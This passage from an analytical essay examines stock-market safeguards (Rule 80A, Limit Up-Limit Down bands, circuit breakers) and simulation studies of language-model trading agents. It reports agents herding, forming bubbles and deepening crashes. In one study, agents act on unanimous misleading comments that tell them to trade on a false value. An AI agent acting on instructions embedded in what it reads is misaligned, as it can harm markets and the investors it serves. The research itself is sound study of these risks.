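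Kuserk, Locke and Sayers studied the rule's first three months and concluded that it did not unduly constrain arbitrage, whereas Overdahl and McMillan found the opposite. Kuserk and colleagues inferred the amount of arbitrage from the gap between stock and futures prices, which stayed small, while Overdahl and McMillan used the exchange's records of the trades. The price gap was an unreliable measure of arbitrage because, under Rule 80A, something else often closed it.

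Goldstein found that the rule reduced stock volatility by a small but statistically significant amount, and more in rising markets than in falling ones. Overdahl and McMillan had found a large reduction that was greater on falling days. Their control days may explain part of the difference. Volatility dropped by 34% on falling days under the rule, and the reduction reaches about 50% only in comparison with the falling control days, when volatility rose by 28%. Eight of those 14 control days came from the turbulent months between September and early December 1987. However, Overdahl and McMillan report that their conclusions held with other sets of control days. With only 20 falling and 19 rising days under the rule, a few unusual days could also have determined which effect looked larger.

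Goldstein and Ergun (2009, *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*) disagree about whether the rule separated the stock and futures markets. Goldstein concluded that it separated them to a limited extent, enough to reduce the volatility that reached stocks. Ergun judged it ineffective. Ergun tested which market moved first, after removing the usual pattern of volatility over the trading day. Futures prices mostly led stock prices, but volatility spread in both directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the rule that it flows from futures to stocks.

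These findings conflict less than the verdicts suggest. If stock prices follow futures prices after nine minutes instead of five, futures still lead, so Ergun's test could still detect the link. The same delay would lower stock volatility measured over short periods, as Goldstein found. None of the studies shows that the rule made share prices fall less.

### From 9 triggers a year to 366

The exchange fixed the threshold at 50 points, which was 1.71% of the Dow in July 1990 but little more than 0.6% at the start of 1998, because the index had roughly tripled. The rule took effect 9 times in 1993 and 30 times in 1994. By 1998 it was restricting arbitrage on ordinary days, taking effect 366 times that year, or about three times every two trading days.

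The NYSE had foreseen the problem, and its first proposal in 1988 allowed it to adjust the trigger to keep it at about 2.5% of the index, but the exchange never raised the trigger above 50 points. In 1998 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets urged the exchange to raise the threshold substantially or abolish the rule. The group's staff had reviewed four studies and found no strong case for keeping the 50-point trigger.

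In February 1999 the SEC approved a new threshold of 2%, with the restriction lifting at 1%. The exchange would convert these percentages into points every quarter. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) notes that a 2% trigger would have applied 42 times in 1998 instead of 366. The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that more arbitrage would increase volatility and harm small investors.

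The SEC approved the change but doubted the rule itself. It wrote that it "may make little sense to single out index arbitrage" from other program trading, because arbitrage keeps prices in the two markets aligned. Restricting arbitrage could disconnect the markets and impose needless costs. The rule also did not cover the many other strategies traders had developed using futures and options.

Because the rule restricted only one strategy, the exchange also had to define that strategy. An order counted as index arbitrage if its purpose was to profit from a price difference between a basket of stocks and an index future or option. An exchange cannot determine that purpose from the order alone, though it can see whether the order is a sale. Four large brokers feared that the exchange's new wording, which covered some forms of "basis trading", would catch trades not normally regarded as index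 arbitrage. The SEC told the exchange to interpret the wording with care, and suggested that the best long-term solution was to reconsider why the rule restricted only some strategies.

With the wider threshold, the rule took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined. In 2005 the NYSE replaced the Dow with its own broader Composite index as the measure of the market. Then volatility returned, and the rule took effect 15 times between January and late October 2007.

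The exchange rescinded Rule 80A on 25 October 2007, a few months after the SEC repealed the uptick rule. According to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007), the exchange did so because it believed that the rule neither restrained nor increased volatility and that markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. The exchange also repeated the SEC's criticism that the rule addressed only one strategy, although the number and variety of strategies had grown markedly over 20 years.

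### How much of the selling the rule removed

Rule 80A strongly affected a small class of traders. The CFTC estimated that index arbitrage accounted for 9% of the stock sold on 19 October 1987. At that share, removing 72% of index arbitrage would have removed about 6.5% of all selling. In the first trading week after the September 11 attacks, index arbitrage made up 13.3% of program trading, or about 3% of NYSE volume, according to Mondo Visione's *Program trading averaged 23.2 percent of NYSE volume during Sept. 17-21, 2001* (2001). Removing 72% of it would have removed about 2% of volume.

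If these shares roughly indicate coverage, the rule could have ended a self-reinforcing fall only when the gain was below about 1.07 using the 1987 figure, or 1.02 using the 2001 figure. A gain of 1.3 requires coverage of 23%. To reach that, a rule this effective would have needed a restricted class responsible for about 32% of the amplifying response.

Even the lower estimates may be too high, because an arbitrageur who sells shares also buys futures. Suppose portfolio insurers sell $100 million of futures. Arbitrageurs who buy those futures and sell $100 million of shares move the selling pressure to the stock market without adding to it. If a rule stops them, the selling stays in the futures market, where New York's market makers can see its effect on the price. Across both markets, the rule's coverage could be close to zero, which would explain why such a large cut in arbitrage had so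 little effect on the index's path.

Recent research suggests that the critics of the 1980s may have been right to worry about index trading but wrong to focus on arbitrage. In *(Why) Have Financial Markets Become More Volatile*, Lochstoer and Muir (2025) found that US stock market volatility has roughly doubled in seventy years, which they attribute to the growth of trading in the market as a whole through futures and index funds. Using past changes in the NYSE's opening hours, they estimate that 10% more trading raises market volatility by 7% to 14%. Since 1960, volatility has risen by 130% for daily returns but only 40% for monthly returns, which suggests that price swings partly reverse within weeks.

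By this account, the pressure comes from everyone who buys or sells the whole market at once, and arbitrageurs are a small part of that group. A rule for AI agents would have the same weakness if it covered only one strategy or one company's model while other agents reacted to the same signal. Covering every order that pushes the price further away would avoid both this weakness and the argument over definitions, but the rule would then also have to cover the futures market, because a seller who can't sell shares can sell futures instead.

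## Price bands, trading pauses and the rush toward a known limit

The tick tests and Rule 80A left most sellers free to trade. American stocks also have a control that applies to everyone, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). Since April 2013, each stock has had a pair of price bands that follow its price through the day, and ordinary trades outside the bands are forbidden. Because the bands are public and bind all traders, LULD helps to test the third premise, that agents do not rush to act before a threshold.

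### Fifteen seconds at the band

The plan's current text is in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). During the trading day, a central data processor calculates a stock's reference level by averaging its trade prices over the last five minutes. The bands lie 5% above and below that level for Tier 1, which covers stocks in two indexes of larger companies and the busier exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a stock). They lie 10% above and below it for Tier 2, which covers most other stocks. Stocks priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and all Tier 1 bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day. The processor moves the bands only when the average has changed by at least 1%, and keeps each reference level for at least 30 seconds.

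The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00, which puts the bands at $23.75 and $26.25. The table adds a sudden wave of selling to this example.

| Time | Best bid | Best offer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | $24.98 | $24.99 | Everyone trades freely between the bands. |
| 10:01:00 | $23.70 | $23.75 | Sellers have used up every bid down to the lower band. The best offer equals the band, so a *limit state* begins. |
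| Next 15 seconds | $23.70 | $23.75 | Anyone may buy at $23.75. Nobody may sell at $23.70. |
| 10:01:15 | $23.70 | $23.75 | Offers at $23.75 remain, so the stock's home exchange pauses trading everywhere. |
| 10:06:15 | | | The exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction. |

The limit state ends early only if buyers take every share offered at $23.75 or the sellers withdraw their offers. More selling can't end it, because a new seller must join the queue at $23.75 or ask for a higher price. For those 15 seconds the lower band works like a direction-restricted rule with a very large restricted class. It stops owners as well as short sellers from pushing the price lower, while purchases at the band go through immediately. At the upper band the roles of buyers and sellers are reversed, and only new selling or withdrawn bids can end the limit state early.

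After 15 seconds the direction restriction becomes a halt, and buyers have to stop trading too, although they may post bids for the auction. According to the SEC's notice, the pauses are meant to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", such as when a price ought to fall. In the earlier example, a share that had lost its largest customer needed four days to fall from 100 to 90 under a daily rule with a threshold of 3. Under LULD the fall would stop at 95, and the auction could then bring the price to 90, or close to it, within several minutes.

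If the limit state ends early, the processor immediately recalculates the average. Suppose the new average is $24.60. The lower band then drops to $23.37, so sellers can push the price down another 38 cents.

Because the reference level follows the price, LULD catches sudden falls and misses steady ones. A stock that starts at 100 and loses 1 every minute is at 80 after twenty minutes. Its five-minute average is 82.5, the lower band is at about 79, and trading has not stopped. In the Flash Crash, the E-Mini fell a little more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and a large stock falling along the same path would probably have stayed within its band. Rule 201 would catch the steady fall because it measures from the previous day's close. The separate market-wide halts, which apply when the S&P 500 is 7%, 13% or 20% below its last close, would also catch it, but only if most other stocks fell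 too.

In 2025 American stocks and funds entered 97,195 limit states, and exchanges declared 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of limit states ended without a pause. Judging from the committee's daily averages, the share was about 98% for Tier 1 company stocks and 88% for Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more. This difference is consistent with large companies' stocks usually having more buyers waiting.

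However, these percentages are not a success rate. In a stock with few orders, a limit state can begin because only one seller's offer is left, and end when that seller cancels it. The committee does not report how many limit states ended through purchases and how many through cancellations, and it does not separate the lower band from the upper one.

### Whether the bands reduced extreme moves

In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, a 2017 paper published by the SEC, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang counted large price moves that soon reversed, which suggests that the price had gone too far. These moves were less frequent under LULD than before regulators introduced any limits for individual stocks. In *Prices and Price Limits*, a working paper on LULD's introduction, Brogaard and Roshak also found that extreme price moves became rarer and less severe.

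Part of this improvement is automatic, because a band keeps extreme prices out of the records even if the same owners still want to sell. Hughes and colleagues also compare one period with another, and markets differ between periods for many reasons.

A stricter test compares LULD with the single-stock circuit breakers it replaced, which paused a stock after a large, fast move but had no bands to block the trades that caused it. Hughes and colleagues found some evidence that LULD did better, but the result depended on the method. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found fewer pauses in Tier 1 than under the old breakers but more in Tier 2. Exchanges cancelled no fewer trades as clearly erroneous under LULD. LULD's main addition to the older pauses was the 15 seconds of direction restriction, so these mixed results are the closest test of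 that restriction, and they support it only weakly.

As part of a proposal to narrow the price bands for funds, the exchanges identified trades in Tier 2 funds, worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million, that the narrower Tier 1 bands would have prevented. In most cases the price had moved back five and ten minutes later, which suggests that those trades were pushing it the wrong way.

The SEC rejected the proposal in an order published in the Federal Register (2024). The exchanges' figures mostly reflected a few heavily traded *leveraged* funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of whatever they track. The SEC objected that these figures showed little about the nearly 2,000 less traded funds in the tier, where narrower bands might interrupt price moves caused by real news.

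### 24 August 2015

The bands' worst day was 24 August 2015, two years after they began. American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. Many NYSE stocks opened late, so traders in exchange-traded funds could not tell what the funds' holdings were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds, compared with an average of 43 a day in 2025.

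Many of those pauses interrupted prices that were recovering, partly because of how the plan sets the first reference price. When a stock opens with a trade, the plan uses the price of that trade, even if panic produced it. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth 95 a share but the fund opens at 70. At that time the bands were twice their normal width for the first 15 minutes, or 10% for a Tier 1 fund, so the upper band would be 77. Buyers raising the price toward 95 would be correcting it, but the band would stop them at 77. If the fund reopened at the band each time, it would pause at 77, 84.7 and 93.2 before it could reach 95.

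This is another case of using the wrong reference level, but here it hinders recovery. A two-sided rule that resets its reference level during a crash can keep the price near the crash level by restricting buyers. This can't happen under Rule 201, which never restricts buyers.

The exchanges then changed how stocks open and reopen. When a stock opened without a trade, they had used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer as the reference level, which could be far from any sensible price. From 2016 they used the previous day's close. NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a 2016 version of the plan, still allowed every venue to resume trading if the home exchange had not reopened a stock within ten minutes. The bands then returned to the reference level from before the pause, so a price that had moved a long way could hit them again almost at once.

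Under the current text, other venues must wait until the home exchange reopens the stock or reports a technical failure. After such a failure, the new reference level is the band the price had reached, and the bands are three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds. The plan also no longer doubles the bands at the start of the day.

### Why a known threshold might attract a fall

The simplest reason to rush is that the threshold would block an order an agent plans to place later. Suppose an AI agent has instructions to sell if a price falls by 6, and a rule will bar sales once it has fallen by 5. The agent can't count on selling at −6, so its safest choice is to sell at −4.9. If thousands of agents have similar instructions, their sales arrive together just above the threshold. LULD's bands go out on a public data feed, so software doesn't have to estimate them.

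*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017; final version with Xing, 2024) shows that a rush can also arise without any such instructions, and without panic or manipulation. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about a stock's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. If the price falls to a set level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

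Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. While the market is open, the optimist can sell some shares after each drop and will always be able to repay the loan. Once the market closes, the optimist can no longer sell, and a 50% fall would wipe out the optimist's own $100. The optimist therefore wants to repay the loan before the market closes, which means selling $100 of shares. Only the pessimists can buy them, and they will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

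Without a circuit breaker, the price in the model is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists value the share at 100, pessimists value it at 90 and optimists hold nine-tenths of the wealth, the price is about 99. When the breaker closes the market, the price has to fall to 90, a drop of about 9. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would start at 95 and drop by only 5. The breaker therefore lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

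Optimists foresee this and start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Their sales lower the price and make it more volatile, which makes the closure more likely. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. The effect disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly have reached the threshold anyway. By contrast, the model predicts that a breaker that closes the market after a rise makes the price less likely to reach the threshold.

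The breaker also helps in the model by making very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices less common, though it makes prices more volatile within the day. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is how far prices fall or how fast.

Chen and colleagues point out that prices from a period without a breaker don't include the rush, so a designer who uses them to choose a threshold will underestimate how often the breaker will be triggered and may set it too close. The SEC checked Rule 201's threshold against past prices this way, although a rule that leaves owners free to sell should be less exposed to the problem.

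The model assumes that the halt lasts until the end of the day and that investors will accept no risk of losing everything. An agent that trades only with its owner's cash has no loan to repay, so this motive would not apply to it, but the motive created by a blocked instruction to sell still would.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

The most famous apparent rush came in January 2016. After a turbulent year, China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A fall of 5% from the previous close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% would close the market for the day.

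The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both levels again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker the same day.

Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute halt. When trading resumed, the index fell to the next threshold, a 550-point loss, in 24 minutes, and the market closed early. The Dow fell about 1.1 points a minute before the halt and more than 8 a minute after it.

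In both countries, a second, more severe threshold was close when trading resumed. In China it was only two percentage points away, and anyone who did not sell within minutes might have to hold until the next day. The current American thresholds are at least six percentage points apart.

But any fall with a gain above one accelerates, even without a threshold. Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. After regulators suspended the circuit breaker, the main Shanghai index still fell by more than 5% on 11 January and by more than 6% on 26 January. The breaker may well have sped up the falls of 4 and 7 January, but two days of data without a comparison aren't enough to measure by how much.

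### Pushing prices to the upper limit

Many stock markets have *daily price limits*, which work like LULD's bands but are set from the previous day's close, stay fixed all day and usually don't trigger a pause. Trading can continue at the limit until the end of the day. In mainland China the usual limit is 10% in either direction.

In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Ting Chen, Wei Xiong and colleagues (2019) studied the accounts of individual investors on the Shenzhen exchange. Large investors tended to buy on the day a stock hit its upper limit and sell the next day. The more they had bought, the more the price later fell back. A likely explanation is that a stock stuck at its limit attracts attention and leaves many would-be buyers without shares, so they return the next morning and the large investors sell to them.

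On Taiwan's exchange, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit of 7%, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit. In the model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, only downward thresholds attract the price. The upward rush therefore seems to have a different cause, such as buyers' fear of missing out or the strategy seen in Shenzhen.

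A direction-restricted rule that also covers price rises could reward the same strategy, because barring purchases above a threshold would leave unmet demand that could all return at once when the rule switched off. Rule 201 avoids this by covering only falls. Another remedy would be to relax the rule gradually instead of ending it at a fixed, publicly known time.

### Studies that find no rush

Researchers can separate a magnet effect from ordinary acceleration only by comparing prices that come equally close to the same level with and without a threshold there. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) did this with futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traded in Osaka under strict price limits and in Singapore under looser ones. They found no sign that the limits attracted prices in Osaka. But traders who feared being locked in there could still sell in Singapore, so they had less reason to hurry.

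Abad and Pascual (2007) studied Spanish shares, where reaching a price limit triggered an auction of about five minutes. Near the limit, prices became more likely to reverse than to continue toward it. Stocks also did not bunch around the 10% threshold of Rule 201.

According to the exchanges' study, American funds that changed tiers had fewer limit states and pauses after moving from 10% bands to 5% bands, and more after moving the other way. This also hints that closer bands do not strongly attract prices, since the opposite should have happened if they did. But a fund moves into the 5% tier, Tier 1, because its trading has increased, and a busier fund has more orders waiting on both sides, which could hide a modest magnet effect.

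The evidence for a rush during falls comes mainly from halts that stopped a whole market and could have lasted until the next day. The studies that find no rush cover brief auctions, a market with an alternative nearby, and a rule that only delayed short sellers. This pattern fits the theory, since the harm from being caught by a threshold depends on how long the restriction lasts and what else a trader can do. But the cases are few and very different. Also, most of the traders in the older studies were people, who could not all react to a published number within a fraction of a second.

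### Whether an open exit reduces the rush

A direction-restricted rule causes less rushing than a halt, but how much less depends on whom it restricts. The table shows what different traders may do once a falling price reaches the threshold.

| Control | Owner who wants to sell | Short seller who wants to buy back | New buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | has to wait | has to wait | has to wait |
| LULD's lower band, for 15 seconds | can sell only at the band or above | free | free, but not below the band |
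| Rule 201 | free | free | free |
| Rule barring every sale that lowers the price | has to wait for a buyer to come up | free | free |

Under Rule 201, an owner who fears a deeper fall can still sell after the threshold is reached, so the rule gives them no reason to sell early. A rule that covered every sale would leave buyers free but stop owners from selling, and owners are the people most likely to rush. Chen and colleagues note that price limits and bans on short selling can have effects similar to those of their circuit breaker. Rule 201 provokes little rushing partly because it blocks so little selling. A rule with enough coverage to stop a strong runaway fall would give many more agents a reason to sell before it took effect.

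Owners would still be better off than in a halt, because buyers can keep arriving and an owner who offers shares at a price the rule allows may sell within seconds. Longer waits carry more risk. If a price typically moves by 0.1% in a minute and each move is independent of the others, it typically moves by about 0.22% over five minutes and 1.5% over four hours, so being locked in for an afternoon is about seven times as risky as a five-minute pause.

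A rule can also be worth having even if it provokes a rush. Suppose the threshold is −5, coverage is 50%, and the rush adds 0.1 to the gain until the rule switches on. The table shows where a fall ends after a first move of −1.

| Gain without a rush | No rule | Rule, no rush | Rule with a rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −5.3 |
| 1.3 | never | −10.3 | −12.2 |

The rush makes the mild fall about a third deeper, although that fall would have ended without any rule. It deepens the runaway fall by about 2 units, which is small compared with the benefit of stopping a fall that would otherwise never end. Mild falls are much more common, so a platform would see the harm far more often than the benefit. A more distant threshold improves the balance because fewer mild falls come close enough to start a rush.

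American exchanges are about to try a price band that restricts direction for hours without an automatic halt. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that they were due to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. based on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $46 on bad news by 7:45, it can trade between $36.80 and $60 all night.

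If the price reaches $36.80, nobody may sell for less, but buyers can keep buying at that price until morning. The exchanges left out automatic pauses because they expected too few overnight orders for a proper reopening auction. A stock's home exchange can still stop trading for the rest of the night, for example if the band is keeping the price from adjusting to news. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a report by another exchange operator, MEMX, had already questioned whether halts add anything useful to bands with a fixed reference level.

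Evidence from this arrangement will build up slowly. Using data from an existing overnight market, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one stock or fund a night, and on average none in the S&P 500. They plan to propose bands that move during the night in time for the end of 2027. Until then, nights when a price nears a fixed band will offer a direct test of whether sellers rush toward a restriction that leaves buyers free.

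### Thresholds that follow volatility

A fixed percentage move is more unusual for some securities than for others. In 2025 the typical Tier 1 company stock moved by 0.21 hundredths of a percent per second, and the typical unleveraged Tier 2 fund by 0.13. The fund's band was 10% away and the stock's 5%, so the fund's band was more than three times as distant relative to its usual movements. A threshold set as a multiple of each price's normal volatility would remove this mismatch and, unlike Rule 80A's 50-point trigger, would adjust automatically as markets change.

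A crash raises volatility, which raises any threshold based on recent moves. Suppose the threshold is four times the average size of the last ten moves. In a calm market with moves of 0.5, the threshold is 2. Then a fall with a gain of 1.3 begins. After two moves the price is down 2.3, which would have triggered a fixed threshold of 2. But the average has risen, so the threshold is now 2.5. The rule switches on one move later, when the price is down almost 4. In the earlier example, a delay of one move added 4 units to the fall. A platform can avoid this delay by measuring volatility only over previous days.

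Agents could also influence a threshold based on very recent volatility. A few agents that wanted more room to sell could trade back and forth to make the price look more volatile. Measuring volatility over a longer period makes this more expensive.

Authorities sometimes tighten price limits in a crisis. On Sunday 22 June 2025, the governors of Thailand's stock exchange cut its daily limits for most shares from 30% to 15%, citing uncertainty about the next day's trading (Stock Exchange of Thailand, *SET Announces Temporary Measures on Ceiling and Floor Limits*, 2025). Tighter limits reduce how far a share can fall in one day, but they also bring the limit closer when investors are already nervous, which is when the model of Chen and colleagues predicts the strongest pull toward it.

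A volatility-based threshold would not by itself prevent a rush, because if the formula is public, agents can calculate the threshold as easily as they can read a fixed one. A platform could draw the threshold at random each day, for instance between −4 and −6. Agents could then no longer all wait to sell until just before a known level. Cautious ones might start selling at −4, so the rush would begin earlier but be more spread out. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many buyers are present at each price, and none of the markets described here has used a random threshold.

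## Simulated markets of AI agents

The fourth premise is that AI agents go wrong in ways a direction-restricted rule can catch. This requires many agents to push the price the same way and to keep pushing after it crosses the threshold. AI agents don't yet trade enough in real markets for anyone to observe this, so the evidence comes from simulated markets in which language models make the decisions.

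### How alike the models' decisions are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trade into two parts. The *corrective* part responds to the gap between an asset's true value and its price. The *non-corrective* part is the rest, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

trade = λ × gap + remainder

Here λ (lambda) is the model's average response, in shares, to a one-dollar gap between true value and price. If λ is 1.5 and a share worth $120 costs $100, the corrective part of the agent's trade is a purchase of 30 shares. If the agent buys only 22, the remainder is −8. "Corrective" therefore means toward the true value, not just against the latest price move.

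A remainder is not necessarily a mistake. Independent remainders mostly cancel out across agents, but correlated ones do not. With N agents, an average correlation of ρ between their remainders, and a variance of σ² for each one:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor. To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation between models of about 0.48.

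| Models averaged | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the typical size of the average remainder (the square root of the variance) by only about 31%.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average capability explained about half of the variation in this correlation, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a knowledge and reasoning test or by users' votes in blind comparisons. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Letting Robinhood's customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore do little to make their agents less alike.

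The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each of the seven models appears in six of them, so one unusual model could influence much of the result. The method also counts any shared reaction to trends or analysts as non-corrective, even a sensible one. A high correlation shows only that the models lean the same way in the same situation, which could mean buying together in a crash.

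### When the shared information is right, and when it is wrong

The same researchers then let models trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. The other participants were a market maker and "noise traders", which bought and sold at random.

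The larger the agents' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value, because the agents acted alike and were right. When agents replaced all the noise traders, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that responded more strongly to a gap between price and value had smaller errors, with a λ of 1.51, 1.25 and 1.15 respectively.

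This doesn't mean that adding agents always helps, because the price in this market responds to the average order per participant. A thousand agents that each buy ten shares move it no further than ten such agents would. The overshoot that occurs when 500 agents each correct too much of the same deviation therefore can't happen here.

Ross and colleagues tested the effect of bad information by showing every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order had moved the price toward the true value when the comments were mixed and neutral, but with the misleading comments that share fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

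The test was severe because the comments were unanimous and never stopped. They also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects agents following instructions. Real news is rarely so one-sided, although thousands of agents could well read the same false report.

A direction-restricted rule would help in one of these markets and do harm in the other, even though the agents' orders look the same in both. Suppose the rule bars all sales once the price is 10% below its reference level. If an asset is worth $100 and the agents wrongly believe it is worth about $75, the rule keeps the price at $90, an error of $10 instead of $25. If the value really falls from $120 to $90, the rule keeps the price at $108, an error of $18, whereas unrestricted agents would soon have brought the price within a few dollars of the true value.

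### Herding and bubbles

A platform would also want to know whether agents copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment, using language models in place of financial professionals. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their hint and follow the crowd.

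The models relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than people. They made the rational choice in 56% to 92% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But most people who give an agent money to invest will ask for profit, and when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise it, the models did herd in situations where following the crowd was the best strategy.

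An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found that models kept prices near the asset's value in a type of market where human traders usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models' final portfolios were more alike than people's, which suggests they used fewer strategies.

Agents can conform more when they see each other's choices directly. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes experiments by De Marzo and others that measured how strongly the most popular choice attracts each agent. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

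The most varied results come from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, who tested 15 models in a market with positive feedback. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The asset is worth 60, and the forecasts determine its price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If the last price was 80 and every agent forecasts 80, the next price is about 79, and the price slowly returns to 60 if agents keep forecasting the last price. If the agents instead expect the rise to continue and forecast 90, the next price is about 88.6. In terms of the gain model, a bubble grows whenever agents forecast a deviation from 60 that is more than 5% larger than the last deviation.

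When all six agents in a market were copies of the same model, results ranged from perfectly stable prices to extreme bubbles. With GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at or very near the asset's value of 60. Five other models produced bubbles, four of them in every run. With OLMO-Think, a small open model, the price peaked at about 954, or 15.9 times the asset's value. The experiment limited this peak by capping forecasts at 1,000, which kept the price from exceeding 955.

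Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in single-model markets, yet bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 mixed runs, some after 25 calm periods. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a platform that tested this mixture once could easily have judged it safe.

When one frontier-model agent, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, joined five agents that followed trends, it began by forecasting 60, earned less than it could have, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini followed it cautiously, and the bubbles grew more slowly. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts, earned two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini, and made the bubbles shorter and sharper.

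Some of the stability may come from the models' memory of the original experiment, which economists first ran with people and published in 2008. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both identified the experiment, although neither could recall how high its bubbles had gone. Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six different models. Markets with five trend-followers produced bubbles every time.

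Still, a rule that exempted models found "stable" in separate tests would have exempted both Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, which then switched to trend-following and joined in the bubbles. A rule applied to each order avoids this problem. It would also have to cover purchases, since the danger here was a rise in prices, and a rule like Rule 201 would not have applied until the crash.

### Agents that sell as prices fall

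Wang and Saxena's simulation is the most useful for choosing a safeguard because it compares several automatic limits in the same market. They first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. The situations differed in the price change over the last five minutes, whether the position was losing money, and whether a headline reported that regulators were investigating the company.

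All three usually sold on the headline, and nearly always the whole position. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna 77% of the time. Without a headline they behaved very differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

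Hundreds of agents then traded for a simulated hour according to these measured probabilities. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. Each share was worth $100 throughout, and other traders bought below that price and sold above it.

Without AI agents, a large outside seller pushed the price down 9.2%, roughly the size of the 2010 crash. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, 23.7% with 800, and 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna's agents had no effect because they did not react to prices.

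In the gain model, a first move of 9.2 grows to 17.3 if the gain is about 0.47, and to 23.7 if it is about 0.61. These estimates are rough because the model leaves out the traders who bought during the fall. They suggest that the agents made a crash much deeper without making it self-sustaining. Doubling the number of agents did not double the implied gain, probably because each agent had only 300 shares to sell. Speed had a larger effect than number. When 400 agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, which implies a gain of 0.74.

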